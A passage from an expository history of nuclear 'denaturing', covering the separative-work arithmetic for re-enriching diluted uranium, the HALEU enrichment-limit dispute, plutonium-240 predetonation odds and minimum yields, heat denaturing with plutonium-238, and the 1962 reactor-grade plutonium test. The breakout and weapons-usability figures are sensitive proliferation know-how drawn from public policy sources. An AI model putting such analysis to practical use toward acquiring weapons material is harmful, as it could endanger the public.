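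Secrecy cannot explain why they did so, because Oppenheimer and Thomas had access to the secrets, but it helps explain why nobody outside could challenge them properly. The Manhattan Project's system for deciding what to declassify began full operation only in March 1946, the month of the report. In April McMahon's committee added strict secrecy provisions to its atomic energy bill, and by August, Wellerstein writes, betraying atomic secrets was punishable by death or imprisonment. An outside physicist could work out that chemistry would not separate two isotopes of uranium, but he needed to know how the bomb worked to judge whether a denaturant would ruin it. Officials at first intended never to release the basic principle of the plutonium bomb, and did not release it until 1951, when the government wanted to use it as evidence in the spying trial of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg.

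Secrecy was less effective at keeping such knowledge from the Soviet Union, whose agreement the plan needed most. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos until June 1946, was a Soviet spy. He may never have reported on denaturing, but he knew far more about weapons than the senators Oppenheimer had briefed.

The same restrictions limited the correction. The twelve scientists could admit that denaturing sometimes failed to prevent a weapon, but they did not name the material, the amount of denaturant or the size of the "large factor". Readers in April 1946 could not learn from their statement whether the warning applied to uranium, plutonium or both.

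## Uranium: what dilution does and how it can be undone

Much of what the consultants hoped for in 1946 proved true of uranium. Uranium with a small enough share of uranium-235 can fuel a power reactor but cannot explode, however skilled the weapon designer. Their assumption that a violator would need a long and visible effort to remove the uranium-238 was less well founded.

### Why diluted uranium cannot explode

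Uranium-238 wastes the fast neutrons that a bomb depends on, and other neutrons escape through the surface of the metal. Using more uranium reduces the fraction that escapes, but the losses to uranium-238 depend only on the mixture. *k* for fast neutrons therefore stays under 1 in any amount of uranium if the share of uranium-235 is below a certain level.

In an article in *Science*, Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) put the minimum enrichment for a nuclear explosion at around 6 percent uranium-235. Ordinary power-reactor fuel is below this, at 3 to 5 percent, and they say this has kept nations and terrorists from simply repurposing it for weapons. Just above the minimum, an explosion is possible in principle but would take far too much uranium to be practical. The amount needed falls steadily as the share of uranium-235 rises, so people have to judge at what point a weapon becomes practical,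 and they still disagree.

Under an agreement with the United States, Russia diluted a large amount of weapon uranium, most of it enriched to above 90 percent, down to about 5 percent. The Arms Control Association's *HEU to LEU = U + SWU* describes the diluted uranium as suitable for power reactors but not usable for bombs. Dilution made the uranium safer in the hands of anyone without an enrichment plant, but it did not limit Russia, which had such plants and could have reversed it.

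### How much of the work is already done

Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in units of separative work. They first assign every mixture a value that depends on *x*, its share of uranium-235:

V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x* / (1 − *x*))

The value is zero for an even mixture and rises as the material approaches either pure isotope. A plant takes in feed and divides it into an enriched product and a depleted waste. The separative work is the value of what comes out minus the value of what went in:

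S = P·V(*x*ₚ) + W·V(*x*_w) − F·V(*x*_f)

Here P, W and F are the masses of product, waste and feed. Because no uranium-235 disappears, F = P(*x*ₚ − *x*_w) / (*x*_f − *x*_w), and W = F − P.

Suppose a plant makes one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 percent uranium-235 from natural uranium, which contains 0.72 percent, and leaves 0.3 percent in the waste. It needs 0.897 / 0.0042, or about 214 kilograms of feed, and discards about 213. The values per kilogram used to calculate separative work are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the waste and 4.856 for the feed, which gives a total of about 192 separative work units.

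Suppose the plant stops partway, at 4.5 percent. One kilogram at 90 percent requires about 21.4 kilograms of this material, and each kilogram takes 6.17 units to make. That is 132 of the 192 units, or 69 percent of the work. The same calculation for 20 percent uranium gives 173 units, or 90 percent. The last column of the table assumes a plant that would take exactly a year to enrich natural uranium to 90 percent.

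| Starting material | Feed for one kilogram at 90 percent | Work already done | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 0.72 percent | 214 kg | None | 12 months |
| Power-reactor fuel, 4.5 percent | 21 kg | 69 percent | Just under 4 months |
| 20 percent | 4.6 kg | 90 percent | 5 weeks |
| 60 percent | 1.5 kg | 98 percent | 9 days |

The early steps take most of the work because the plant has to handle so much unwanted uranium-238. NTI's *A Little Enrichment Goes a Long Way* (2019), a primer from an organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, represents natural uranium as 993 blue gumballs for uranium-238 and 7 red ones for uranium-235. Removing 860 blue gumballs raises the enrichment to 5 percent. Removing another 105 raises it to 20 percent, and 27 more to roughly 90. The effort is not exactly proportional to the gumballs removed, but NTI puts the three stages at 70, 20 and 10 percent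 of the total, which is close to what the formula gives.

### What this does to warning time

Dilution gives other governments much of the delay the consultants wanted when a country has reactor fuel but no enrichment plant, because the country must first build one. If it already has a plant, using the diluted fuel as feed saves it more than two thirds of the enrichment work, and the delay is only the time the plant needs to finish the rest.

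These times cover only enrichment. A violator would first have to convert the reactor fuel, usually a solid oxide, into a gas and rearrange a plant laid out for low enrichment. After enrichment, the violator would still have to turn the product into metal and build a weapon. But a government could prepare much of this in advance without touching any fuel that inspectors were watching.

Iran's enrichment program has brought this arithmetic into public debate. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, calculated that Iran had already done 99 percent of the work needed to enrich its 60 percent uranium to 90 percent. This is slightly higher than the table's figure, probably because the center assumed richer waste in the last step, which takes more feed but less work. In May 2026 the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, told a senator that the 60 percent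 uranium was "only weeks away" from weapon grade, according to Navy Times' *Energy secretary* (2026).

Others objected that enriched uranium is not a bomb. Scientific American pointed out that after the bombing of Iran's Isfahan complex in June 2025, the uranium was probably in tunnels whose entrances Iran had since buried. To make a weapon, Iran would have had to recover the uranium, finish enriching it, convert it to metal and build explosive devices. That is a fair correction to the claim that a weapon was weeks away. But uranium enriched to 60 percent has hardly any dilution left to undo, so dilution no longer gives the warning it was supposed to.

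### Centrifuges

In the Department of State's April text, the twelve scientists based their estimate of one to three years on plants like those at Oak Ridge. The Manhattan Project had also tried to enrich uranium with centrifuges, but dropped them in favour of other methods.

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at very high speed. The heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the outer wall, leaving the gas nearer the middle slightly richer in uranium-235. Each machine adds so little enrichment that engineers connect many into a cascade. A cascade uses a small fraction of the electricity of the wartime methods and does not need a giant building. A power reactor needs tonnes of fuel every year, far more uranium than a small weapons programme, so a plant too small to supply one reactor may still be big enough to make bomb material.

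This weakened both parts of the 1946 assumption. Re-enrichment became faster for a country that already had centrifuges, and a secret plant became harder for outsiders to find. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Uranium Enrichment* (2021) explains that a country that has mastered centrifuges can arrange them to make either reactor fuel or weapon-grade uranium. Where countries may enrich uranium legally, inspectors must again monitor how owners use a permitted plant, which the consultants had tried to avoid.

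Destroying known plants doesn't solve the problem either. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear policy specialist at Harvard, told Air Force Times that "you just can't bomb knowledge away". After the United States and Israel struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran Watch judged that any further enrichment for weapons was more likely than ever to happen at secret sites, and that Iran would probably start from its surviving stock of enriched uranium.

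But centrifuges have not spread everywhere. Four companies held more than 99 percent of the world's commercial enrichment capacity in 2022, judging by figures in the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, an industry source. Kemp and colleagues think this concentration effectively prevents most nations from turning fresh reactor fuel into weapons. If they are right, denatured uranium is safe in most countries partly because few can enrich it, and that protection will shrink if more learn how.

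### Denatured uranium-233

In the 1970s many nuclear planners expected uranium to run short. They wanted to extract plutonium from used fuel and reuse it as fuel, which would have made a bomb material an ordinary commercial product. In 1976 the physicists Harold Feiveson and Theodore Taylor pointed to a possible alternative based on thorium, which turns into uranium-233 in a reactor. Undiluted uranium-233 is about as suitable for bombs as plutonium, but uranium-238 can dilute it. Under the proposals, the fuel would contain at least seven atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-233, which would limit uranium-233 to about 12 percent of the uranium.

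The arrangement closely resembled the 1946 plan. A few guarded centres under international control would extract the bomb materials from used fuel, keep the plutonium, and send only denatured uranium to national reactors. This arrangement improved on the earlier plan by not relying on denaturing plutonium.

Amory Lovins, a physicist who worked for the environmental group Friends of the Earth, objected in 1979 that this was not a technical fix. He calculated that at 12 percent, about 85 percent of the enrichment work was already done, and the formula above gives the same result. Uranium-233 is also easier to separate, because its mass differs from that of uranium-238 by five units, compared with three for uranium-235. A centrifuge's output rises with the square of that difference, which makes the job nearly three times easier. A weapon also needs less uranium-233 than uranium-235. Combining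 these factors, Lovins estimated that enriching the denatured fuel to a usable level would be one or two hundred times easier than enriching natural uranium.

He also objected that the added uranium-238 would produce some plutonium in every national reactor, though several times less than in an ordinary one. The international centres, he argued, would hold large stocks that a host government could seize, and their work would spread and legitimise the technology for extracting bomb materials.

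Lovins opposed nuclear power altogether, and his hundredfold figure compares denatured fuel with natural uranium, the hardest starting point. He allowed that enriching the denatured uranium would be somewhat harder than extracting plutonium from fresh plutonium fuel, and that thorium fuel cycles were probably easier to safeguard than plutonium ones. But he thought thorium cycles were worse than the existing practice of using low-enriched uranium once and storing it. He also acknowledged that Feiveson and Taylor had offered denatured thorium only to show that less dangerous fuel cycles might exist. Later enthusiasts claimed that it solved the problem, which Taylor himself called "a snare and a delusion".

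### Where the 20 percent line came from

In 1954, American officials put the theoretical minimum enrichment for a uranium explosive much lower than 20 percent, the official line between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium. Later descriptions can make that line look like a fact of physics. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI writes that 20 percent is "generally taken to be" the lowest concentration practicable for weapons. The Belfer Center's *The Iran War* goes further and describes it as the level at which a uranium explosive becomes theoretically possible.

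In December 1953 President Eisenhower offered to share nuclear technology through the Atoms for Peace programme. The National Security Council decided the following August that fuel for research reactors abroad should be "of less than weapons grade", but nobody had officially defined weapons grade. The job of proposing a rule went to Lawrence Hafstad, who directed reactor development at the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency then in charge of American nuclear work. *Research Reactors for Foreign Application* (Hafstad, 1954), his memorandum, drew on information from Los Alamos.

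Brown and Glaser reconstruct Hafstad's proposal in *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium*. Hafstad estimated that even an unlimited mass of uranium could not explode if it was enriched to less than about 5 percent, and he considered uranium of up to 10 percent safe in any quantity. Between 10 and 20 percent, he also wanted a cap on the total that any one country could hold. He thought a weapon made from 20 percent uranium would "require the utmost ingenuity", but he did not call it impossible. He seems to have allowed up to 20 percent because reactors designed for richer fuel could use it without much loss of performance or extra cost.

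The cap did not last. Hafstad had expected most customers to want very small reactors, but many bought larger ones and preferred fuel at the full 20 percent. Countries with ambitious programmes would soon have exceeded the cap. In 1958 the United States also gave up the enrichment limit and began exporting weapon-grade uranium, almost 18 tonnes by 1978. It then started a programme to bring research reactors back below 20 percent. Brown and Glaser found that nobody considered restoring the cap, although Hafstad had made it a condition for allowing anything above 10 percent.

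By 1980 an international study had called enrichment of 20 percent or less "a fully adequate isotopic barrier" to weapons use. Kemp and colleagues report that the American regulator had adopted the same limit the year before in its rules on physical protection. They also cite J. Carson Mark, who had headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos for decades and who told Congress in 1984 that uranium was usable in weapons down to 10 percent. The regulators' reasons for setting aside the earlier findings remain classified. Kemp and colleagues suggest that the exemption seemed harmless when only research reactors used such fuel, in small amounts, and planners expected plutonium to become the main worry.

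Another argument for the 20 percent line, at least in research reactors, is that fuel with less uranium-235 contains more uranium-238, and so produces more plutonium. Glaser (2006), in *On the Proliferation Potential of Uranium Fuel for Research Reactors*, weighed the uranium and plutonium risks together at different enrichments to test the case for staying just under 20 percent. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says that as one risk falls the other rises, with plutonium the greater concern below 20 percent. Diluting the fuel further could therefore make the uranium safer without making the reactor safer overall.

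### The dispute over fuel between 10 and 20 percent

The missing cap matters again because companies want to build power reactors that need more highly enriched fuel. The industry calls uranium in roughly this range high-assay low-enriched uranium, or HALEU, and most designers favour 19.75 percent, just under the legal limit. Kemp and colleagues counted more than ten US government-funded reactor concepts that would use HALEU, some in quantities far larger than a research reactor holds.

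They argued that uranium enriched above about 12 percent could make a practical weapon without further enrichment, and that a single power reactor might hold enough for one. They estimated the explosive force using a Manhattan Project formula and published data, but had to approximate the constants because the exact values come from classified weapon tests. They accepted that stray neutrons from uranium-238 could start the chain reaction too early and lower the yield, but thought the result would still be devastating.

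Kemp and colleagues asked for a limit of 10 to 12 percent on the enrichment of power-reactor fuel. If reactors kept using richer fuel, they wanted operators to guard large amounts of it as strictly as bomb material, to prevent theft and not only detect it early. They also asked Congress to order a new study by weapons-laboratory experts, with independent review. They warned that without restrictions, countries with the richer fuel would be "only days away from a bomb".

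A lower enrichment limit would restrain countries and thieves that have no centrifuges more than a country that has them. By the separative-work formula, the plant that needs a year to produce weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium would need eight or nine weeks with 10 to 12 percent feed, compared with about five weeks with 20 percent feed.

Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, found the argument unconvincing in several respects. They wanted regulators to weigh the risk against the fuel's benefits, and thought the *Science* article had dismissed the real costs of a lower limit. In that article, Kemp and colleagues had called the economic consequences of such a limit modest for many reactor designs.

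The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body with more than 10,000 members, answered in an open letter that September. It noted that research reactors had used such fuel for over sixty years with no evidence of attempted diversion, credited international inspection, and rejected any change that the United States made alone. The record is real, but it comes mainly from reactors with small amounts of fuel, and the dispute is about reactors with large amounts. The society also accused the article of calling uranium weapons-usable just because some finite mass could sustain a chain reaction. That misreads the article, since Kemp and colleagues put that threshold at about 6 percent enrichment and their practical limit at about twice that.

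The society had a better case against the phrase "only days away", which it called inflammatory and unsupported. The article gives no timetable for turning fuel into a weapon, and the phrase is plausible only for a government that has already designed the weapon and prepared everything else. The society also said in its letter that the work would be highly complex, and impossible for certain types of fuel.

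Jill Hruby, then head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees nuclear weapons and non-proliferation within the Department of Energy, replied in January 2025. In *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks*, Hruby (2025) wrote that the agency regularly evaluated the risks and was finalising plans to commission a National Academies report. Most of the existing evaluations were classified, so outside physicists, much as in 1946, could follow the argument but not check the evidence that would settle it.

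Lyman (2025), in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, noted that public reports from American laboratories describe direct use of this fuel in a weapon as impractical but not impossible. Yet no quantity of it receives the highest level of protection. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency also still classes all uranium enriched to less than 20 percent as "indirect use" material.

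In 2026 Congress's audit office, GAO, reported that the Department of Energy had awarded two companies $1.8 billion to build capacity to produce the fuel. That July, NNSA's non-proliferation office described in *DNN Sentinel* (2026) how it was diluting surplus highly enriched uranium to make more of the fuel for industry.

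## Plutonium: why calculation told against denaturing

Adding enough uranium-238 to uranium-235 prevents a nuclear explosion, but no proportion of plutonium-240 does the same for plutonium-239. It only makes a weapon less predictable and often weaker. Physicists at Los Alamos had most of this reasoning by July 1945, eight months before the consultants proposed leasing denatured plutonium to nations.

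### A denaturant that barely dilutes

Uranium-238 protects reactor fuel because it wastes fast neutrons. Plutonium-240 does not waste enough of them to give plutonium a similar threshold. A fast neutron that strikes a plutonium-240 nucleus will often split it, releasing energy and more neutrons, much as in plutonium-239. Even pure plutonium-240 could sustain a fast chain reaction if there were enough of it, so no mixture of the two isotopes ensures that *k* stays below 1.

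The added isotope raises the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction, but not by much. The Department of Energy's *Nonproliferation and arms control assessment of weapons-usable fissile material storage* (1997) says that the critical mass of reactor-grade plutonium is only slightly larger than that of weapon-grade plutonium, and that the difference is not a major obstacle.

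In a reactor that runs on slow neutrons, plutonium-240 rarely splits. It mostly absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-241, which is a good fuel, so the reactor recovers some of the loss. This is still nearly the reverse of what a denaturant should do, because plutonium-240 hinders the slow-neutron chain reaction in a reactor but contributes to the fast chain reaction in a bomb.

The consultants had better grounds for thinking that plutonium-240 would be hard to remove. It differs from plutonium-239 by one unit of mass, whereas the two main uranium isotopes differ by three, so separating the plutonium isotopes is harder than enriching uranium. According to an official passage reproduced in *Findings on Plutonium* (Edwards, 1998), the United States considered spending billions of dollars in the 1980s on a plant to turn reactor-grade plutonium into weapon-grade. But this difficulty matters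 only if a violator has to separate the isotopes to make a weapon.

### Stray neutrons and premature start

Weapon designers dislike plutonium-240 because its nuclei occasionally split on their own, a process called spontaneous fission. This is rare for any single nucleus, but even a small piece of metal contains so many nuclei that it emits neutrons constantly. Plutonium-239 does the same at a rate tens of thousands of times lower, so the neutron output depends mostly on the other isotopes. Mark, a former head of theory at Los Alamos, wrote in *Explosive properties of reactor-grade plutonium* (1993) that reactor-grade plutonium emits about five times as many stray neutrons as weapon-grade.

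A stray neutron can lower a weapon's yield only during a short interval. Until the weapon's material has come together enough for *k* to reach 1, any chain reaction dies out. The designer wants to start the reaction later, when *k* is near its highest value. In a premature start, a stray neutron starts it between these two points, and the energy released pushes the material apart too soon, so less of the plutonium splits and the yield is lower.

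Spontaneous fission is random, so a premature start in a given weapon can be predicted only as a probability. Let *x* be the average number of stray neutrons that would start a chain reaction during the vulnerable interval. The chance of no premature start is exp(−*x*), which is 90 percent if *x* is 0.1. With five times as many stray neutrons and everything else unchanged, *x* is 0.5 and the chance falls to 61 percent.

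| *x* with weapon-grade plutonium | Chance of no early start | Chance with five times the neutrons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90 percent | 61 percent |
| 0.3 | 74 percent | 22 percent |
| 1 | 37 percent | Under 1 percent |

These values of *x* are illustrative and do not describe any particular weapon. The middle row is probably closest to the verbal description in the National Academy of Sciences' *Management and Disposition of Excess Weapons Plutonium* (1994), which says that weapon-grade plutonium has "some chance" of a premature start and calls the probability with reactor-grade plutonium "very large".

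The table gives the odds of some loss of yield, not of failure. The last column would discourage a designer who wanted the full yield every time, but a stray neutron near the end of the interval reduces the yield only a little, while one at the beginning reduces it a lot.

Los Alamos learned about this problem in the summer of 1944, when measurements on reactor-made plutonium forced the laboratory to abandon its first plan for a plutonium bomb. The isotope responsible, plutonium-240, then began to look useful as a safeguard. The physicist Leo Szilard tentatively suggested denaturing plutonium in March 1945, and a group of Chicago scientists under James Franck proposed it less cautiously that June. By then Los Alamos had nearly finished a weapon that worked with some plutonium-240 in it, and the bombs exploded in New Mexico and over Nagasaki both contained a little.

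### The yield that isotopes cannot lower

The case against denaturing plutonium rests mainly on what happens when the chain reaction starts too early, at the worst possible moment. If the plutonium has so many stray neutrons that one is always available, the reaction begins as soon as *k* passes 1. It grows slowly at first, because *k* is barely above 1, and the material keeps coming together in the meantime. By the time the reaction has released enough energy to push the material apart, *k* is well above 1 and the explosion is already large.

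Adding more plutonium-240 makes a yield near the minimum more likely without lowering the minimum. It supplies more neutrons, but a chain reaction cannot grow until *k* reaches 1, however many neutrons are present.

The National Academy of Sciences put this minimum at "one or a few kilotons" for a fairly simple weapon like the Nagasaki bomb, whatever the mixture of isotopes. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT.) Mark put it in the hundreds of tons. The gap matters less than it seems, because the distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows only with the cube root of the yield. Halving the yield shortens that distance by about a fifth. The Academy estimated that a one-kiloton bomb would have roughly a third of the Hiroshima bomb's radius of destruction, with about a fifteenth of its yield.

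The calculation applies to a weapon that otherwise works. If builders made a serious mistake, they could get much less than a kiloton or nothing, but they could make the same mistake with weapon-grade plutonium. The consultants' plan relied on the isotopes in reactor-grade plutonium to prevent its use in a bomb. The calculation shows that the isotopes would not prevent this, though it does not show that anyone who obtained the plutonium could make a bomb.

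Two other isotopes make reactor-grade plutonium harder to work with. Plutonium-238 gives off heat, and plutonium-241 gradually decays into americium-241, whose penetrating gamma rays increase the radiation dose to anyone who handles the metal. The Academy judged the radiation a difficulty but not a prohibitive one. A government worried about its workers' health might choose cleaner plutonium, but other governments could hardly base a treaty on the assumption that it would.

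### What Oppenheimer had worked out by July 1945

Between the New Mexico test and the bombing of Nagasaki, Oppenheimer sent a memorandum on expected yields to General Thomas Farrell and Captain William Parsons, who were preparing to use the bombs. He expected the first plutonium bomb used in combat to yield the equivalent of 12,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT. He put the chance of a less than optimal performance at about 12 percent, of a yield below 5,000 tons at about 6 percent, and of a yield below 1,000 tons at about 2 percent. He did not expect a yield much below 1,000 tons unless a component malfunctioned. Mark gives the same odds in his 1993 paper.

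Oppenheimer's 12 percent corresponds to an *x* of about 0.13. In the same weeks, General Groves wrote that he expected the risk to rise from 12 to 20 percent as the Hanford reactors increased production, because faster production created more of an "undesirable isotope". A 20 percent risk corresponds to an *x* of about 0.22, or roughly three quarters more stray neutrons. Groves still expected an explosion on the order of thousands of tons.

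Oppenheimer therefore knew in 1945 that plutonium-240 lowered a weapon's chance of reaching full yield, and that the worst likely yield was still around a kiloton. This is hard to reconcile with the claim he signed in March 1946 that no known method could use the material with the denaturant left in. The claim was true of uranium diluted far enough, but his own memorandum suggested it was false for plutonium.

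In Oppenheimer's defence, the memorandum concerned plutonium with very little plutonium-240, and in 1946 nobody had made plutonium with 20 or 30 percent of it. To apply the estimate to such material, he would have had to notice that the minimum did not depend on the isotopes. Having just calculated the minimum, he could easily have noticed this, but no surviving document shows that he did so before March.

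If he meant only that nobody could use such material to good military effect, his own laboratory's history is evidence against that claim. Seven months before the New Mexico test, the Manhattan Project expected its first plutonium bombs to yield much less than a kiloton, and it kept building them.

The memorandum may also explain the unspecified "large factor" in the twelve scientists' statement of April 1946, though this is only a guess. A drop from Oppenheimer's expected yield to about 1,000 tons is a factor of 12 to 20, which would fit plutonium well.

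### The assessments of 1976 to 1994

The question returned in the 1970s, with plans to reuse plutonium from power reactors. For economic reasons, these reactors keep their fuel in place for a long time, so their plutonium contains a large share of plutonium-240. Reactor sellers and officials in France, West Germany and elsewhere argued that such plutonium was useless for weapons, or nearly so. By their argument, ordinary commercial operation would do the denaturing that the consultants had assigned to the Authority.

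Victor Gilinsky, a member of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, attacked this belief in a speech at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In Edwards's excerpt, he called it an "old notion" revived by people who wanted to exempt plutonium from strict controls. He said that even simple designs could make powerful weapons "reliably in the kiloton range", though with some uncertainty about the yield. In 1976 Robert Selden, a scientist at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, also rejected the idea of denatured plutonium in a technical briefing to officials.

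Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reached a similar conclusion the following year. Its report *Nuclear Proliferation and Safeguards* (1977) stated that many nations could build explosives with predictable yields without testing them. The yields could be as high as 10 to 20 kilotons with weapon-grade plutonium or suitable uranium, and "in the kiloton range" with reactor-grade plutonium. A designer using reactor-grade plutonium would thus give up perhaps nine tenths of the yield, which is a real military loss but leaves the material far from safe to lease.

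The Office of Technology Assessment also said that a country that seized a plutonium extraction plant, or the stocks held there, might make explosives "within days" if it had secretly developed a weapon beforehand. The consultants had counted on two or three years, but much of that time was for removing the denaturant, which such a country could leave in.

Amory Lovins, who did not work at a weapons laboratory, had criticised denatured uranium-233 the year before he turned to plutonium in *Nature*. In *Nuclear weapons and power reactor plutonium*, Lovins (1980) argued that a modestly sophisticated design could produce powerful and predictable explosions from power-reactor plutonium, and that denaturing it was not possible. He acknowledged that various effects on a weapon's physics could make the yield much harder to predict and reduce the expected yield to one that would devastate only a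 modest part of a city.

Whether that unpredictability would put a government off is more a military judgement than a technical one. In a 1976 essay that Edwards also excerpts, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter doubted that it would. An attacker already cannot be sure that its weapons will survive on the ground, get through air defences and reach the target, and Wohlstetter thought these uncertainties together were larger than the uncertainty about yield. His point is strongest for a country that wants a few bombs as a last resort. An army planning to use a weapon near its own troops would care much more about how large the explosion would be.

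Mark wrote his 1993 paper to settle whether a terrorist group, or a state close to having nuclear weapons, could make a damaging explosive from the plutonium in ordinary power-reactor fuel. He noted that the relevant facts had long been public and that he was only assembling them. He concluded that plutonium of every grade is potentially explosive and that inspectors should apply the same safeguards to all of it.

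The National Academy of Sciences addressed the question in 1994 because the end of the Cold War had left the United States and Russia with large amounts of surplus weapon plutonium. It found that "virtually any combination" of plutonium isotopes could make a weapon, though some were less convenient or efficient than others. A simple design would have an assured yield of one to a few kilotons, and an advanced design would yield more.

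These assessments share some people and sources, so they are not fully independent calculations. Mark chaired the weapons task force that advised the Office of Technology Assessment, and Selden sat on it. The Academy cited Mark's paper, together with a secret Livermore study, for its statement about advanced designs. The Department of Energy's 1997 assessment repeats much of the Academy's text almost word for word.

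The overlap is less troubling because the argument about the minimum yield takes only a few steps and doesn't depend on an obscure measurement. Oppenheimer had reached a similar figure three decades before Selden's briefing. Outsiders have to take more on trust about the exact minimum, on which Mark and the Academy differ, and about what an advanced design could achieve. In 1962 the United States also exploded a device made with what it later called reactor-grade plutonium, although critics dispute how much that test proved. Some of them, such as the physicist Alexander DeVolpi, still treat denaturing as workable.

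### Denaturing by heat

A later proposal used plutonium-238 instead of plutonium-240. Plutonium-238 has a half-life of about 88 years, compared with 24,000 years for plutonium-239, and gives off roughly 300 times as much heat for the same mass. Enough of it in reactor plutonium might make the metal too hot for a weapon to tolerate. The argument about minimum yield counted against the 1946 version but not this one, because heat could damage the weapon before anyone tried to set it off, so the timing of the chain reaction would not matter.

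The most detailed case for denaturing with plutonium-238 came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *An Evaluation of the Plutonium Denaturing Concept as an Effective Safeguards Method*, Heising-Goodman (1980) examined how much of the isotope would protect the fuel of light-water reactors, the common type that uses ordinary water, and how quickly such reactors could produce it. She wanted a level that would deter governments as well as smaller groups. In a conference paper of the same year, *Plutonium Denaturing*, she concluded that 5 percent by weight would be enough. If the rest of the metal were plutonium-239, the plutonium-238 would then give off about fifteen times as much heat as the plutonium-239, going by the ratio of 300.

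According to passages Edwards reproduces from the Department of Energy's 1997 assessment, weapon builders have well-developed ways of dealing with the heat, which would not be a significant hurdle even for developing states or subnational groups. The assessment made an exception only for nearly pure plutonium-238, which produces so much heat that a weapon would not be stable. International rules similarly exempt plutonium from safeguards only when more than 80 percent of it is plutonium-238.

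The gap between 5 percent and 80 percent is very wide. Part of it may come from different standards, since a mixture can deter or slow some builders without stopping all of them. But the safety of a 5 percent mixture, like that of the 1946 plan, depends on the skill of weapon designers, which improves over time. Uranium enriched to less than about 6 percent does not have this problem, because no design can make it explode.

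Heat also has practical drawbacks as a safeguard. The people who make and transport reactor fuel would have to cope with it every day, whereas a violator would have to do so for only a few weapons. Power reactors produce only small amounts of plutonium-238, through a chain of neutron absorptions and decays that starts from uranium-235, so somebody would have to make more and blend it in. The protection would also fade in storage, because half of the plutonium-238 would decay within 88 years, while nearly all of the plutonium-239 would remain.

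## Plutonium: the 1962 test, national programmes and the dissenters

In July 1977 the United States government revealed that it had exploded a nuclear device made with reactor-grade plutonium in 1962. Until then, the public case against denaturing plutonium had rested on calculations. The successful test did not end the argument, because the government withheld so many details that critics still dispute what it tested.

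### What the two governments disclosed

On 27 June 1994, the US Department of Energy, which is responsible for American nuclear weapons, released further details of the 1962 test in a fact sheet, *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium*. The department called the test successful and gave its yield as less than 20 kilotons. The test's purpose was to learn whether reactor-grade plutonium was feasible as a nuclear explosive. Britain had supplied the plutonium under a 1958 defence agreement. The department withheld the exact yield, the amount of plutonium and its isotopic composition because it thought these would help countries trying to build weapons.

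The Department of Energy also explained why American weapons use weapon-grade plutonium even though reactor-grade plutonium would work. Reactor-grade plutonium is much more radioactive, which complicates the design, manufacture and storage of weapons. Using it would require expensive factories with remote-handling equipment and raise concerns about exposing service personnel to radiation. American law also bars the military from using plutonium made in commercial reactors.

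The announcement embarrassed the British government. In 1993 Baroness Chalker, a Foreign Office minister, had told the House of Lords that plutonium from commercial power stations was "not suitable for weapons manufacture", according to Statewatch's *BNF plutonium used in US tests*. The Foreign Office withdrew the claim ten days later and said she had been "improvising", policy analyst Gregory Jones writes in *Reactor-Grade Plutonium and Nuclear Weapons* (2018).

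Jonathan Aitken, a defence minister, confirmed in a written parliamentary answer on 4 July 1994 that the plutonium was British (Hansard, 1994). He accepted that the test had shown a nuclear explosive was feasible, but said "significant technical difficulties" would complicate making and storing a weapon. On 15 July he named the military reactors at Calder Hall and Chapelcross as the source (Hansard, 1994). Lord Henley, answering for the government in the Lords that month, called the object an "experimental nuclear device" and repeated that plutonium's usefulness for weapons depends on its isotopes (Hansard, 1994). The ministers were distinguishing a device that explodes from a weapon that an army can store, and much of the later dispute is about which of the two matters.

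### Which grade was it?

American officials now recognise an intermediate grade. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021), weapon-grade plutonium has less than 7 percent plutonium-240, fuel-grade has from 7 to just under 19 percent, and reactor-grade has 19 percent or more. The fuel-grade category dates only from the early 1970s. Before then, as John Carlson and colleagues at the Australian Safeguards Office explain in *Plutonium Isotopics*, everything above 7 percent was reactor-grade. The 1962 material could therefore have been called reactor-grade whether it contained 8 percent plutonium-240 or 25 percent. The British confirmation doesn't narrow this down, since Britain calls anything above 8 percent reactor-grade.

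Several critics think the plutonium was fuel-grade. Carlson and colleagues placed it near the weapon-grade end of that range, though their office later raised its estimate to 14–18 percent. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, has published a figure that implies 13 or 14 percent. Pellaud, a former deputy director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency, put it at 12 percent in 2002, citing a private communication from someone he did not name. That year he also questioned whether all mixtures of plutonium deserve the same concern (Pellaud, 2002).

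The critics' best evidence is that the British reactors, Calder Hall and Chapelcross, existed mainly to make weapon-grade plutonium, so their operators normally removed the fuel early, before much plutonium-240 had built up. The physicist David Albright and two co-authors concluded in 1997 that the test material was "definitely" fuel-grade.

Jones (2013) made the most detailed case for a higher figure in *What Was the Pu-240 Content of the Plutonium...?* He found that in October 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission had asked Hanford for plutonium with 20 percent plutonium-240. To make it, the operators had to leave fuel in the reactor far longer than usual, and the fuel kept swelling and rupturing. They gave up after nearly two years, having made some plutonium with 15 percent plutonium-240. When the Soviet Union suddenly resumed nuclear testing in September 1961, there was no time for another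 attempt, and the Americans turned to Britain.

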